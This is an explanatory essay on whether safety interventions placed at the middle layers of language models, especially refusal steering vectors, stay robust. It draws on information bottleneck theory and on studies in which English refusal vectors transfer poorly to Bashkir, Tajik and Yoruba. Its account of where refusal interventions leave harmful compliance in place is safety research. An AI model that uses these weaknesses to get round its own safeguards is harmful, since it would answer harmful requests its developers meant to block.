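# Do compressed intermediate representations make safety interventions more robust?

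## The question, and the terms needed to answer it

A safety intervention on a large language model is any change or check meant to prevent harmful behaviour. Developers can intervene on the input, for example by placing an instruction before the user's question; on the output, by filtering the text; or inside the network, by altering the numbers it computes. Interventions inside the network usually target the middle layers. One argument for this choice, based on information theory, is that middle layers have discarded the input's wording and kept its meaning, so an intervention fitted there should still work when the wording changes.

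Suppose a developer has used two lists of English questions, one harmful and one harmless, to compute a vector that makes a model refuse when added to its internal state. Users will paraphrase, write in other languages, and make harmful requests forty turns into a conversation. Where in the network should the developer add the vector so that it still works on these inputs?

Two experiments cover the language part of this case. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages*, added an English refusal vector at one layer and counted how often models complied with 572 harmful requests in each of 14 languages. In Gemma-2-9B, compliance fell to zero for most languages, but in Yoruba it fell only from 58% to 28%. Ivanova (2026), in *Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?*, ran the same test on Qwen2.5-14B with three more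 languages, using layer 30 of 48. Compliance fell from 24% to 1% in Belarusian, from 88% to 41% in Bashkir and from 92% to 43% in Tajik.

Ivanova also compared refusal vectors across layers. The Bashkir signal matched the English one best at around layers 35 to 40, and the Tajik signal at around 20 to 25, so the layer that suited English was not the best one for either language. Ivanova applied the English vector only at layer 30, and another layer might have worked better. The study also used only one model, and Ivanova could check only some of the machine translations.

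### Layers, tokens and the residual stream

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It turns each token into a vector, a list of hundreds of numbers in small models and up to tens of thousands in large ones, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers (GPT-3 has 96). In a transformer, the design behind most current language models, each layer computes something from the vector it receives and adds the result to that vector. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls the running total the residual stream, which at any depth equals the token's starting vector plus everything the layers so far have added.

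A token's hidden state, or representation, at a given layer is the value of its stream after that layer. Each layer has a component called attention that copies information from one token's stream to another's, so the hidden state at the end of a question can reflect the whole question. After the last layer, a matrix converts the hidden state into a score for every token in the vocabulary, and the model picks its next token according to these scores. Because models have different numbers of layers, a layer's position is easier to compare as a relative depth. For example, layer 30 of 48 is at about 63%.

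The stream has the same number of dimensions at every layer, so the middle is no narrower than the ends. Elhage and colleagues point out that information stays in the stream unless a later layer deletes it, and they found hints that some components do delete information. They also call the stream a bottleneck because so many neurons share it. Halfway through a 50-layer model, the neurons in earlier layers outnumber the stream's dimensions by a hundred to one. This crowding makes hidden states hard to interpret but does not by itself remove information from them.

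### Reading and writing

Reading a hidden state means detecting a property in it, usually with a probe, a small classifier that researchers train on hidden states with known labels. A linear probe computes softmax(Wh + b), where h is the hidden state and W and b are learned. The result is a probability for each label, such as "harmful" and "harmless". A good score shows that the property can be recovered at that layer, but not that the model uses it.

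Writing means changing the hidden state while the model generates text. The developer's refusal vector is a steering vector, and the standard recipe for one is the difference in means:

v = (average h over harmful prompts) − (average h over harmless prompts)

The intervention is then

h ← h + αv

where α sets the strength. Suppose hidden states had only two dimensions, with harmful prompts averaging (3, 1) and harmless ones (1, 1). Then v = (2, 0), and at α = 0.5 every hidden state moves by (1, 0). Wang and colleagues computed such vectors from 128 harmful and 128 harmless prompts, at every layer and at several token positions near the end of the instruction. They kept the vector whose removal reduced refusals most on separate validation prompts, and for the adding experiment applied it to all tokens at its own layer.

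The shift is the same for every input, whatever its hidden state. *Kernelized Activation Steering* (Abdullaev, Pham and colleagues, 2026) regards this as the method's main weakness. If the hidden states for the wanted behaviour form two separate clusters, their average lies in the empty space between them, and v points there. The fixed shift can have little effect on unfamiliar inputs, and increasing α to compensate can damage unrelated abilities. Transfer to Bashkir therefore depends on both the quality of the English vector and how the model represents Bashkir prompts at the chosen layer.

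Practitioners often choose which layer to steer by finding where a probe performs best. *Read-Best Is Not Steer-Best* (Wang, Dang and colleagues, 2026) tested this practice on emotions in three models that handle text, sound and images. The best layer for probes ranged from 29% to 100% relative depth, while the best layer for steering stayed between 48% and 74%. In one model, probes did best at the last layer, but adding a "joy" vector there raised the measured probability of joy by only 0.02, no more than a random vector did. Adding it at four middle layers together raised the probability by 0.55. Part of that gap comes from using four layers instead of one, since adding it at a single middle layer raised the probability by 0.15, with a margin of error that just reached zero. The study tested emotions, not refusals, but its results are reason enough to keep evidence from probes separate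 from evidence about steering.

### Before, inside and after the network

Instead of using a steering vector, a developer can intervene on the model's input or output. They can tell the model in a system prompt to refuse certain requests, or filter out questions before they reach the model. On the output side, they can raise the scores of tokens that begin a refusal, such as "Sorry", or run a classifier over the finished answer.

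Output scores look fragile because they depend on the wording of a particular language. To measure refusal, Wang and colleagues had to collect the typical first words of a refusal separately for each language, by prompting the model and reading its responses. A rule that favours the English "Sorry" will do little for an answer in Thai, and a keyword filter on the questions has the same weakness. A system prompt is less exposed than it seems, because its tokens pass through every layer, including the middle ones, along with the question, and so also affect the hidden states.

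### The argument in four claims

Bartoszcze, Munshi and colleagues (2025) make a version of the argument in their survey, *Representation Engineering for Large-Language Models*. They report that methods which change one layer always choose a middle one, usually layer 15 or 16 in models of 7 to 8 billion parameters. They cite measurements of "significant information compression at intermediate depths" and argue that interventions work better at these layers than at early or final ones because of how these layers separate stable from context-dependent information. They also caution that most of the supporting studies used models under 10 billion parameters, and that some searches found a different best layer for each concept and model. The fallback they describe is to try all the layers.

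What the survey sets out to explain is effectiveness. To get from there to robustness takes more steps, and it helps to write them down separately:

1. The middle layers of a language model are compressed.
2. What they discard is surface detail, such as wording and language, and what they keep is meaning.
3. A direction learned there therefore transfers when the surface of the input changes.
4. Safety interventions there are therefore more robust than interventions at the input or the output.

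Each claim can fail even if the ones before it hold. A layer might be compressed but have lost something other than wording. It might represent meaning well in general but represent harmful requests in Tajik in a way that the English vector does not affect. A vector might transfer to every language on the list but still work less well than one sentence in the system prompt. Claim 4 is a comparison, so experiments that test only steering cannot settle it.

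The claims can also be true for reasons other than the ones given. If steering works best at 60% depth, that may be because enough layers remain to process the change, regardless of compression. A successful intervention in the middle layers is therefore weak evidence for claims 1 and 2.

### Two meanings of "compressed"

The strict meaning comes from information theory. Entropy, written H(X), measures uncertainty in bits: if a user sends one of eight prompts, all equally likely, the entropy is 3 bits. Mutual information, I(X;T), is the number of bits that knowing T tells you about X:

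I(X;T) = H(X) − H(X|T)

where H(X|T) is the uncertainty about X that remains once T is known. If four of the eight prompts are in English and T reveals only whether the prompt is English, 2 bits of uncertainty remain and the mutual information is 1 bit. With X as the prompt and T as a layer's hidden states, a fall in I(X;T) is information loss: the exact input can no longer be recovered. Information bottleneck theory uses the term in this sense when it recommends representations that keep little about the input beyond what predicts the output.

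Standard language models do not appear to lose information in this way. Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, proved that in a randomly initialized transformer, after any finite number of training steps, two different prompts give different hidden states with probability one. The proof assumes exact arithmetic and smooth components, so rounding could in principle break the guarantee. They therefore also ran billions of comparisons on six models and found no two prompts with the same hidden state. They also wrote an algorithm that rebuilds the exact prompt from the hidden states of one layer. Where their theorem holds, H(X|T) is zero and I(X;T) equals H(X) at every layer. *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States* (2026) adds that only one prompt is correct, and the hard part is computing it efficiently.

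The other meaning of compression is geometric. Hidden states show spectral compression when most of their variance lies in a few directions. Prompt entropy measures this, despite its name. Intrinsic dimension, another common measure, is the number of coordinates needed to describe the hidden states locally.

How the points are spread out does not determine how much information they preserve. If we represent the eight prompts as eight points in a plane and shrink one axis to a thousandth of its length, almost all the variance lies along the other axis. No information is lost, because stretching the shrunken axis back recovers each prompt. If we instead send the four English prompts to one point and the other four to a point far away, the points are very spread out, but 2 of the 3 bits are lost.

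Real networks show the same divergence. *Geometric and Information Compression of Representations in Deep Learning* (2026) found the two kinds of compression negatively correlated in its experiments. It explains that this can happen because mutual information falls both when hidden states cluster tightly and when the network adds a lot of noise, which spreads the clusters out. Geiger (2020), in *On Information Plane Analyses of Neural Network Classifiers*, had already reviewed earlier work and concluded that the information loss researchers plotted was often geometric compression.

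Arguments for steering tend to shift from one meaning of compression to the other. *Generalization or Memorization* (2025), a steering paper, argues that when a network maps many inputs of one class to nearly identical hidden states, it necessarily discards what is specific to each input and so lowers the mutual information. This doesn't follow, because in a network without noise, even a tiny difference between hidden states is enough to tell two inputs apart. The survey by Bartoszcze and colleagues uses measures such as prompt entropy as evidence of information compression. Spectral compression can also have a cause with no obvious link to meaning. *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs* (2025) traces it in middle layers to extremely large values on the first token of the input.

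If the strict reading of claim 1 fails, claim 2 needs rewording too. The middle layers still contain the prompt's wording, but it may occupy directions with little variance, or directions that a steering vector barely affects, which could be enough for the developer's purpose. The relevant property is then abstraction, the degree to which a hidden state reflects meaning and ignores wording. Neither depth nor low prompt entropy guarantees abstraction, so researchers have to test for it, for example by checking whether a question and its translation get similar hidden states.

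### Three meanings of "robust"

The paraphrases, languages and long conversations that worry the developer are examples of natural distribution shift, in which later inputs differ from those used to build the vector but nobody designed them to defeat it. Natural shift is the main concern here because the compression argument is about changes in surface form. Robustness to deliberate attack is harder to achieve, since an attacker can go beyond rewording and search for any input that moves the hidden state to where the vector no longer works.

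Even for natural shift, how robust an intervention appears depends on whether one measures the size of its effect or the harm that remains. In Ivanova's experiment, the vector cut compliance with harmful requests by 47 percentage points in Bashkir and 23 in Belarusian, but the model still answered 41% of these requests in Bashkir and 1% in Belarusian. *Does Steering Break Your Model?* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) measures the size of the effect. Its retention score divides the average improvement from steering in Chinese, Korean, Italian and Spanish by the improvement in English. For a safety measure, the remaining harm usually matters more, and it depends heavily on how safe the model was in that language before the intervention.

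The word can also mean that the model keeps its general abilities while the intervention is active. The rate of compliance with harmful requests doesn't measure this, since a vector that made the model refuse everything would score perfectly. Refusal vectors carry this risk. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) computed separate directions for 11 sets of refusals and found them geometrically distinct, yet steering along any of them led to much the same trade-off between refusing harmful requests and refusing harmless ones. Distribution shift can also make side effects worse. When Yang and colleagues moved from English to other languages, the behaviour they were steering towards often persisted, but the answers became less fluent and less relevant to the question.

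## Why the information bottleneck theory suggests intervening at compressed layers

The claim that a compressed layer keeps meaning and drops wording is based on the information bottleneck, a 1999 method for summarizing data. Starting in 2015, researchers also used it to explain why deep networks work on new inputs. The theory does not cover safety interventions, but it implies that a vector fitted on compressed hidden states should contain less of whatever the compression removed.

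### The trade-off between compression and prediction

Anyone who compresses a signal has to decide what is worth keeping. Tishby, Pereira and Bialek (1999), in *The information bottleneck method*, let a second variable settle this. X is the signal, T is its summary, and Y is what the summary should help predict. If X is a speech recording and Y is the transcript, the speaker's voice is irrelevant. If Y is the speaker's identity, the voice is what matters. The method looks for the T that minimizes

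I(X;T) − β I(T;Y)

The first term is the number of bits that T retains about the signal, which should be small. I(T;Y) is the number of bits that T provides about Y, which should be large. The number β sets how much weight a bit about Y gets relative to a bit retained about the signal. At β = 0 only the first term matters, so every signal gets the same summary. As β grows, T becomes more detailed.

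A summary T of an input X can't contain more information about Y than X does, so I(T;Y) is at most I(X;Y). This is the data processing inequality. If the two are equal, T is a sufficient statistic for Y. A minimal sufficient statistic is the simplest one and can be computed from any other. Exact minimal sufficient statistics that compress the input are rare, and *The Information Bottleneck Problem and Its Applications in Machine Learning* (Goldfeld and Polyanskiy, 2020) describes the bottleneck as an approximate version of them.

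Suppose the developer's prompts have only two attributes. The meaning s is +1 for harmful and −1 for harmless, and the wording w is +1 for a command and −1 for a polite question. Half the prompts are harmful, and w matches s in 90% of them. Let Y be s. A prompt then has 1.47 bits of entropy: 1 bit for the meaning and 0.47 for the wording once the meaning is known. The possible summaries compare as follows:

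| What T keeps | Cost, I(X;T) | Benefit, I(T;Y) |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 0 |
| Wording only | 1 | 0.53 |
| Meaning only | 1 | 1 |
| Both | 1.47 | 1 |

Keeping only the meaning is better than keeping both because the extra 0.47 bits add no information about Y. In *To Compress or Not to Compress*, Shwartz-Ziv and LeCun (2023) call such bits superfluous information, written I(X;T|Y). Keeping the meaning is also better than keeping nothing when β exceeds 1.

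Tishby and colleagues also derived the rule that the best summary follows in general. It assigns signal x to summary t with a probability proportional to

p(t) exp(−β D[p(y|x) ‖ p(y|t)])

where D measures how far the prediction of Y from t departs from the prediction of Y from x. Two prompts that lead to the same prediction of Y therefore get the same summary, however differently they are phrased. This is the theory's best support for claim 2, that compression discards surface detail, and it holds only for differences in phrasing that have no bearing on Y.

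### From one summary to a stack of layers

In *Deep Learning and the Information Bottleneck Principle* (2015), Tishby and Zaslavsky applied the method to deep networks by treating each layer as a summary of the one before. The data processing inequality then implies that information about the input, and about Y, can only fall or stay the same from one layer to the next. They argued that each layer of a good network removes mostly irrelevant information, so going deeper resembles lowering β.

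Their case that this helps with new inputs rests on a bound. A summary can look more informative on n training examples than it really is, and the gap is at most of the order of

K|Y| / √n

where K is the number of values T can take and |Y| is the number of labels. They approximate K as 2 to the power I(X;T). Removing one bit about the input then halves K, which tightens the bound as much as collecting four times as many examples. The raw input has the most information about Y but far too many possible values, and they concluded that "Compression is thus necessary for generalization." Later work has corrected the bound.

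Schwartz-Ziv and Tishby (2017), in *Opening the black box of Deep Neural Networks via Information*, looked for this compression in networks small enough to measure. The inputs were the 4,096 possible patterns of 12 bits, and the networks learned to give each pattern one of two labels. Rotating a pattern did not change its label, and grouping the patterns by rotation gives 64 groups, so a minimal sufficient statistic needs at most 6 of the input's 12 bits of information. They trained 50 networks from different random starting points and plotted each layer as a point on the information plane, which has I(X;T) on the horizontal axis and I(T;Y) on the vertical one.

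During the fitting phase, the first few hundred passes through the training data, the layers moved up the plane as they gained information about the label. They then moved left over thousands of passes as they lost information about the input, which is called the compression phase. The training objective didn't reward compression. Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby attributed it to the randomness of training, arguing that once errors are small, the updates to the network are mostly noise, which erases details that the labels don't depend on. They believed that compression largely explains why deep networks don't overfit, but critics have since disputed both the compression phase and its role in preventing overfitting.

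Compression did not always help, even in these experiments. Information about the label mostly kept rising during the compression phase when the networks trained on 85% of the patterns, but it fell significantly when they trained on 5%, so the networks were discarding relevant information too.

The theory also gives no reason to prefer the middle layers of a network. If information about the input can only fall with depth, the last hidden layer is the most compressed, so a developer relying on the theory alone would intervene there. The case for intervening at the middle layers needs a further premise about what the late layers of a language model do.

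### A worked example with wording and meaning

To see what compression could do for an intervention, let a layer represent each prompt as

h = (s, bw)

where b is the strength of the wording in the hidden state. At b = 1 wording is as prominent as meaning, and at b = 0.1 the layer has compressed it. This is compression in the geometric sense. The bottleneck itself would recommend b = 0, since in a network without noise any other value preserves all 1.47 bits.

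Among harmful prompts the average of w is 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8, so their hidden states average (1, 0.8b). Harmless prompts average (−1, −0.8b). The difference in means is

v = (2, 1.6b)

The developer wanted a vector for harmfulness, but part of it represents command wording. That part accounts for 39% of the vector's squared length at b = 1 and 0.6% at b = 0.1.

Suppose the developer uses v as a classifier that labels a prompt harmful when v·h is positive. The margin, s(v·h), is positive when the label is correct, and a larger margin leaves more room for error. It equals 2 + 1.6b² when the wording matches the meaning and 2 − 1.6b² when it does not. Now suppose the correlation reverses, so that most harmful requests are phrased as polite questions and wording matches meaning only 10% of the time. The last two rows of the table add random noise with a standard deviation of 0.5 to both coordinates.

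| | b = 1 | b = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Margin when wording matches meaning | 3.6 | 2.016 |
| Margin when it does not | 0.4 | 1.984 |
| Average margin, original data | 3.28 | 2.01 |
| Average margin, reversed data | 0.72 | 1.99 |
| Errors with noise, original data | 4% | 2.2% |
| Errors with noise, reversed data | 34% | 2.4% |

The reversal cuts the average margin by 78% at b = 1 and by about 1% at b = 0.1. Without noise, neither classifier makes a mistake, but at b = 1 most prompts are now so close to the boundary that the classifier mislabels a third of them under moderate noise. If b is above about 1.12, every mismatched prompt gets the wrong label even without noise.

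Compression has such a large effect because wording affects the score twice, through the vector and through the hidden state. Making wording's contribution to both ten times smaller makes its influence on the score a hundred times smaller. Claim 3 says that a direction learned in a compressed layer transfers. More precisely, the vector should still work when the wording changes, to the extent that the layer has shrunk wording relative to meaning.

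Some of the damage at b = 1 comes from the fitting method, since a classifier that used only the first coordinate would be perfect at any b. *Understanding the Failure Modes of Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (2020) suggests that a better fitting method might still miss that classifier. It studies max-margin classifiers, which choose the boundary that leaves the most room between the classes. On realistic data, such a classifier gets more room by sorting most examples by an unreliable feature and using the reliable ones for the exceptions, so it relies on the unreliable feature even when a boundary that ignores it exists. Shrinking that feature in the hidden state would reduce the advantage of this shortcut for max-margin classifiers too.

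### What the training target leaves out

The example assumed that Y was exactly the distinction the developer cares about. But a network compresses for the task it was trained on, so it may discard information that a safety intervention later needs.

Add a third attribute, u, which is +1 if the user is at risk of self-harm and −1 otherwise. The training target did not depend on it, so the network shrank it too. To keep the sums short, let the wording vanish completely, so that h = (s, cu), where c is the strength of the new attribute. The developer collects prompts from users at risk, 75% of which happen to be harmful requests, and prompts from other users, 25% of which are. The average of s is 0.5 in the first list and −0.5 in the second, so the difference in means is

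v = (1, 2c)

At c = 1, risk accounts for 80% of the vector's squared length, and the vector classifies every user correctly. At c = 0.1, risk accounts for only 4%. The vector then responds almost entirely to harmful requests, so it misses every at-risk user who asks a harmless question. At c = 0, the layer has lost the risk attribute, and by the data processing inequality no later layer can recover it. Compression therefore makes a vector more robust when it shrinks a misleading attribute, but less robust when it shrinks the attribute the vector is meant to detect.

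Wang, Guo and colleagues (2022) proved a general version of this in *Rethinking Minimal Sufficient Representation in Contrastive Learning*. Contrastive learning trains a network to give similar representations to two views of the same thing, such as two crops of an image. The minimal sufficient representation keeps only what the views share. They showed that, for any later task, it loses exactly the task-relevant information that is in the first view but not the second. For example, a video's soundtrack and picture may share enough information to identify a person but not enough to track an object. They proposed adding a term to the training objective that increases the representation's mutual information with the input, which is the opposite of compression. This improved three standard methods on image classification, detection and segmentation. Shwartz-Ziv and LeCun expect the problem to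 grow as developers build more applications on the same base model.

How much current models discard is a separate question. In *What do your logits know?*, Fedzechkina, Gualdoni and colleagues (2026) showed images to three vision-language models and asked whether a certain object was present. Linear probes on the hidden states also recovered almost everything else about the scene, including the colours of background objects that no question mentioned. This is reassuring about attributes like u. However, they reported probe results from the best layer for each attribute, so a particular middle layer may still represent some attributes weakly.

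### When the data change

The bound that links compression to generalization applies to new examples from the training distribution. Reversing the correlation between wording and meaning changes that distribution, so the bound no longer applies. The vector at b = 0.1 still worked after the reversal because s determined Y completely, so wording gave no further information about Y.

Suppose instead that meaning is hard to extract, and the network's best cue for it agrees with Y only 80% of the time, while wording still agrees 90% of the time. The cue provides 0.28 bits about Y and the wording 0.53. If T can take only two values, it retains the most information about Y by recording the wording and dropping the cue. After the reversal, this summary is right 10% of the time, while the cue would still have been right 80% of the time. A bottleneck keeps whatever predicted Y during training, whether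 or not the relationship is stable. Researchers have developed bottleneck methods for distribution shift, but the original objective has no term for it.

### What Y is for a language model

Language models are trained mainly to predict the next token, so *Toward a Theoretical Understanding of Transformer Attention* (2026) writes the bottleneck objective with the preceding text as X and the next token as Y. This changes the result of the example, because the next token depends on wording as well as meaning. If commands get curt answers and polite questions get polite ones, Y includes both the meaning s and the wording w. Keeping both then takes 1.47 bits and provides 1.47 bits about Y, while keeping only the meaning takes 1 bit and provides 1. For any β above 1, the bottleneck keeps the wording.

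The exact phrasing of a question may hardly affect the model's answer, but its language does, since a question in Tajik usually gets an answer in Tajik. The theory therefore gives the developer more reason to expect an intervention to transfer across paraphrases than across languages.

Voita, Sennrich and Titov (2019), in *The Bottom-up Evolution of Representations in the Transformer*, measured how information about individual tokens changes across layers. They trained small transformers on the same data with different objectives, grouped the hidden states into 10,000 clusters and estimated mutual information from the clusters. In the model that predicted the next token, information about the current token fell from layer to layer while information about the next one rose. The late layers therefore also encode wording, but of the output instead of the input. This could supply the missing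 premise in the argument for intervening at the middle layers, where the input wording has faded and the output wording has yet to form.

The results from Voita and colleagues support that picture only in part. Two separate stages were clear in a different kind of model, one that fills in masked words, where information about the input token fell and then recovered in the top two layers. (The data processing inequality allows this because it applies to all the hidden states in a layer together, and attention can bring information back to one token from others.) In the next-token model, the two changes overlapped, with no distinct middle stage. Voita and colleagues also point out that each token's hidden state supplies information to later tokens, so it can be useful to keep details that the very next token does not need.

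In a larger test, *Learning is Forgetting* (Conklin, Hosking and colleagues, 2026) followed OLMo2 7B, an open language model, through its training and found the two phases that the theory predicts, first a gain in information about the text that follows and then a slow compression of the input. Models below 7 billion parameters had difficulty compressing late in training. But the analysis averages over all layers, so it cannot show that the middle layers are more compressed than the rest, and it counts token identities as the relevant information, Y. Fedzechkina and colleagues consider it an open question what Y is for assistants that answer questions, write captions and handle follow-ups.

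### From reading to writing

The bottleneck objective describes how much T reveals about X and Y, but it has no term for the effect of changing T. *Generalization or Memorization* still uses it to justify a steering vector. The vector runs from the average hidden state when a model recites memorized text to the average when it generalizes, on the grounds that hidden states are more compressed when the model generalizes. Whether moving a hidden state towards the generalizing states makes the model generalize depends on the later layers.

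The worked example shows how the two uses differ. Adding v = (2, 1.6b) to the hidden state of a harmless prompt moves the first coordinate from −1 to +1, as the developer intended. It also moves the second coordinate, which represents wording, by 1.6b. Commands and polite questions lie 2b apart on that coordinate, so the push covers 80% of the distance between them. Compression reduces b, but the percentage stays the same because the push and the distance are both proportional to b.

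The effect on the output depends on how later layers weight the two coordinates. Suppose the model's tendency to refuse is the first coordinate plus g times the second. Adding v then raises that tendency by 2 + 1.6bg. If g is 1, the wording component contributes 44% of the effect at b = 1 and 7% at b = 0.1, so compression helps. If later layers amplify the wording signal back to full strength, with g = 1/b, it contributes 44% at both values of b. The wording was harmless for the classifier because the hidden state contributed a second factor of b, but in steering the second factor is g, which depends on the later layers and can be large.

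Shafran and Geva (2026), in *Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment*, measured this dependence in four language models of 7 to 9 billion parameters, using 50 concepts and five depths. For small changes, they show that the effect of adding a vector on the probability of a concept's tokens is a product of three factors:

- Capacity is how strongly the output reacts to any movement along the vector.
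- Responsiveness is how much room the context leaves for the concept. It is low when the concept's tokens have almost no probability to begin with, or already have nearly all of it.
- Alignment is whether the resulting change favours the concept's tokens over others.

Capacity was concentrated in a median of 23 to 47 directions, depending on the model, or about 1% of the residual stream's dimensions. So most directions in a hidden state have little effect on the output, and a direction's variance does not necessarily show whether it has a large effect. Steering had 84% less effect when capacity was low and 95% less when responsiveness was low. Low alignment could reverse the effect, so that the vector suppressed the concept it was meant to promote.

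The most important finding for robustness is that the effective directions changed with the context, so a vector that was well aligned in one context could be badly aligned in another. A paraphrase or translation could therefore weaken a steering vector even if the layer represented the text's meaning perfectly, because the later layers would respond differently to the same vector. Responsiveness also limits steering. While the text stayed fluent, about 94.5% of the probability that steering added went to tokens already in the top 2.5%. If an unfamiliar prompt makes refusal very unlikely, a vector may not be able to cause a refusal without making the text less fluent.

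A direction can even detect a property perfectly and still steer the model the wrong way. Galeone, Ettorre and colleagues (2026), in *Perfect Detection, Failed Control*, asked Gemma 2-2B about things that do not exist, such as the capital of "Norlandia". From layer 5 of 26 onwards, both a linear probe and the difference in means separated these questions from questions about real things without error. But adding the difference in means made the model refuse less often and invent more answers. They attribute this to a mechanism that copies the unfamiliar name into the output and overwhelms the signal that the name is fake.

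For some behaviours, one direction works for both reading (detecting the behaviour) and writing (changing it). In the same model, a single direction detected whether an answer would be wrapped in code formatting and, when added at layers 20 to 25, removed the formatting every time. The researchers built this direction from the model's output vocabulary, and a direction computed from hidden states was nearly perpendicular to it. They also found that the angle between the reading and writing directions did not predict which behaviours a developer could steer.

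Information about the later layers can improve a steering vector. When Shafran and Geva restricted probes to high-capacity directions, median steering performance rose by 17% to 118% across the four models, while detection accuracy fell by only 3%. Since detection barely changed, the original probes had steered less well mostly because they included directions that the later layers don't use.

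## Whether networks compress, and whether compression explains generalization

Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby concluded from their small networks that training makes hidden layers lose information about the input, and that this loss is why networks cope with new inputs. Much of the dispute since then has been about how to measure that information, I(X;T). Ordinary networks lose very little information in the strict sense, and their 2017 curves mostly tracked how tightly hidden states cluster. Clustering may still help the developer, but showing that it does requires an argument that doesn't rely on information loss.

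### What the bins measured

Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby (2017) computed I(X;T) by dividing each neuron's range, from −1 to 1, into 30 equal bins and recording only which bin each value fell into. Saxe, Bansal and colleagues argued in *On the information bottleneck theory of deep learning* (2019, updating a 2018 conference paper) that the compression phase came from combining these bins with the networks' activation function, tanh. An activation function is the fixed curve that turns a neuron's summed input into its output. Tanh flattens out at −1 and 1, while the more common ReLU sets negative values to zero and leaves positive ones unchanged.

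Saxe and colleagues show the effect with a single neuron. It receives a normally distributed input x, multiplies it by a weight w and applies the activation function. Weights usually grow during training. With bins of width 1/15, as in the 2017 study, the measured information works out as follows:

| Weight w | tanh, bits | ReLU, bits |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2.6 | 1.1 |
| 1 | 4.9 | 3.3 |
| 10 | 2.0 | 5.1 |
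| 100 | 1.2 | 6.8 |

At w = 100, nearly every tanh output falls into the first or last bin, so the measured information drops towards one bit. But tanh is invertible, so in exact arithmetic the neuron loses no information about x at any weight. ReLU loses information because it sends all negative inputs to zero, yet its measured information keeps rising as w grows.

Whole networks behaved the same way. Saxe and colleagues reproduced the compression phase with tanh, but when they switched to ReLU, information about the input rose throughout training in every ReLU layer. Larger networks trained on handwritten digits showed the same contrast under an estimator that doesn't use bins.

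Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby replied in the conference's public review forum that the critics "don't know how to estimate mutual information correctly", and presented a ReLU network with both phases. Saxe and colleagues then tried two more estimators and still found no compression. Lorenzen, Igel and Nielsen (2021) recount this exchange in *Information Bottleneck*. Chelombiev and colleagues later got mixed results using bins that adapt to the network's activity, which makes the number of bins matter less. Of the studies that Lorenzen and colleagues list, six observed compression, six did not and nine had mixed results.

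In a network without noise, the true mutual information between a continuous input and a hidden layer is generally infinite, so a better estimator cannot settle whether the network compresses. To get a finite number, researchers have to assume bins or noise that the network does not contain. Saxe and colleagues point out that two networks that compute exactly the same function can then get different values.

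Lorenzen and colleagues avoided this by making the rounding part of the network. They trained networks in which each neuron could take only 256 values, so they could compute the mutual information exactly. On the 2017 task, the output layer compressed with both tanh and ReLU. The last hidden layer compressed with tanh, but no hidden layer did with ReLU. So the original finding was not purely an artefact of the bins, but it does depend on the activation function, as the critics said.

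The information loss also depended on having very few neurons. A digit classifier with a two-neuron layer compressed slightly but was less accurate, reaching only about 90%. Wider networks exceeded 95% and showed almost no information loss before the output. Two neurons with 256 possible values each have 65,536 joint states, while 4,096 such neurons, a typical width for a mid-sized language model, have 2 to the power 32,768.

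### Compression as clustering

*Estimating Information Flow in Deep Neural Networks* (Goldfeld, van den Berg and colleagues, 2019) showed that I(X;T) equals H(X) for almost any weights when the inputs come from a finite list and the activation function always increases, as tanh does. For the 4,096 input patterns in the 2017 study, I(X;T) is therefore 12 bits throughout training. As Goldfeld and colleagues shrank the bins, the measured curves converged on this constant.

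They then added a little random noise to every hidden neuron, during both training and use, so that I(X;T) became finite and described the network as it actually ran. Small amounts of noise made little difference to performance. A digit classifier made about 50 errors with or without it.

In a noisy network, the mutual information I(X;T) roughly reflects how many groups of hidden states remain distinguishable. In one demonstration, a single tanh neuron learned to separate the inputs −3, −1 and 1 from the input 3. I(X;T) rose as the four outputs moved apart, then fell each time outputs with the same label merged at the flat end of the tanh curve. When noise was added to the 2017 network, I(X;T) likewise fell when hidden states from the same class bunched together. In networks without noise, the binned measurements tracked the same bunching. Goldfeld and colleagues also found bunching in a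 network with no activation function and in a small example with a variant of ReLU, so the flat ends of an activation function are not its only cause.

This is geometric compression, which is all the worked example with wording and meaning needed. So the developer can drop the strict claim and keep the argument, as long as a language model's hidden states cluster by meaning. The experiments with small classifiers can't show that they do, because the classifiers' clusters formed around the training labels, and a language model's training label is the next token.

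### Whether compression causes generalization

Saxe and colleagues tested the second conclusion, that compression explains good performance on new inputs, with linear networks. These have no activation function, so the mutual information can be calculated exactly, assuming a noise level. Some of these networks generalized well and others overfitted, in both cases without compressing. Tanh networks trained on 30% of the patterns compressed strongly and still overfitted to some degree. Goldfeld and colleagues found a similar mismatch when they constrained the weights of the noisy 2017 network so that its neurons rarely reached the flat ends. Compression and the late rise in test loss both disappeared, and test accuracy rose from 97% to 98%.

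Experiments also contradicted the proposed cause of compression, which was the randomness that comes from computing each training update on only a sample of the data. Saxe and colleagues removed this randomness by computing every update from the full training set, and the tanh networks compressed just as much.

One of their experiments does support part of the developer's argument. They gave a linear network 100 inputs, of which 30 affected the answer and 70 were noise. Total information about the input rose during training, but information about the 70 irrelevant inputs rose at first and then fell. The fall happened while the network was learning the task, with no separate compression phase. A layer can therefore suppress irrelevant detail while its total I(X;T) goes up. To test claim 2, that compression removes surface detail, researchers need to measure information about wording and information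 about meaning separately, rather than the total.

The bottleneck objective itself also has a problem when the input fully determines the label, as it did in the 2017 task. A summary can then copy the label for a random fraction of inputs and leave the rest blank. Every bit it retains about the input is also a bit about the label, so no summary of that size does better, even though this one involves no gradual abstraction. Minimizing I(X;T) − β I(T;Y) then means keeping nothing when β is below 1 and the whole label when β is above 1, so deeper layers cannot be explained as gradually more compressed summaries produced by lowering β. If the network classifies every input correctly, all its layers also contain full information about the label, so they cannot differ in I(T;Y). This objection is weaker for language models, because a text seldom determines its next token.

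### New measures of compression

*A Generalized Information Bottleneck Theory of Deep Learning* (Westphal, Hailes and Musolesi, 2025) responds to the critics by replacing the quantity they object to. It starts from synergy, the information that several features of the input provide only in combination. For example, if the output is 1 exactly when two random bits differ, neither bit alone gives any information about the output, but the two together determine it.

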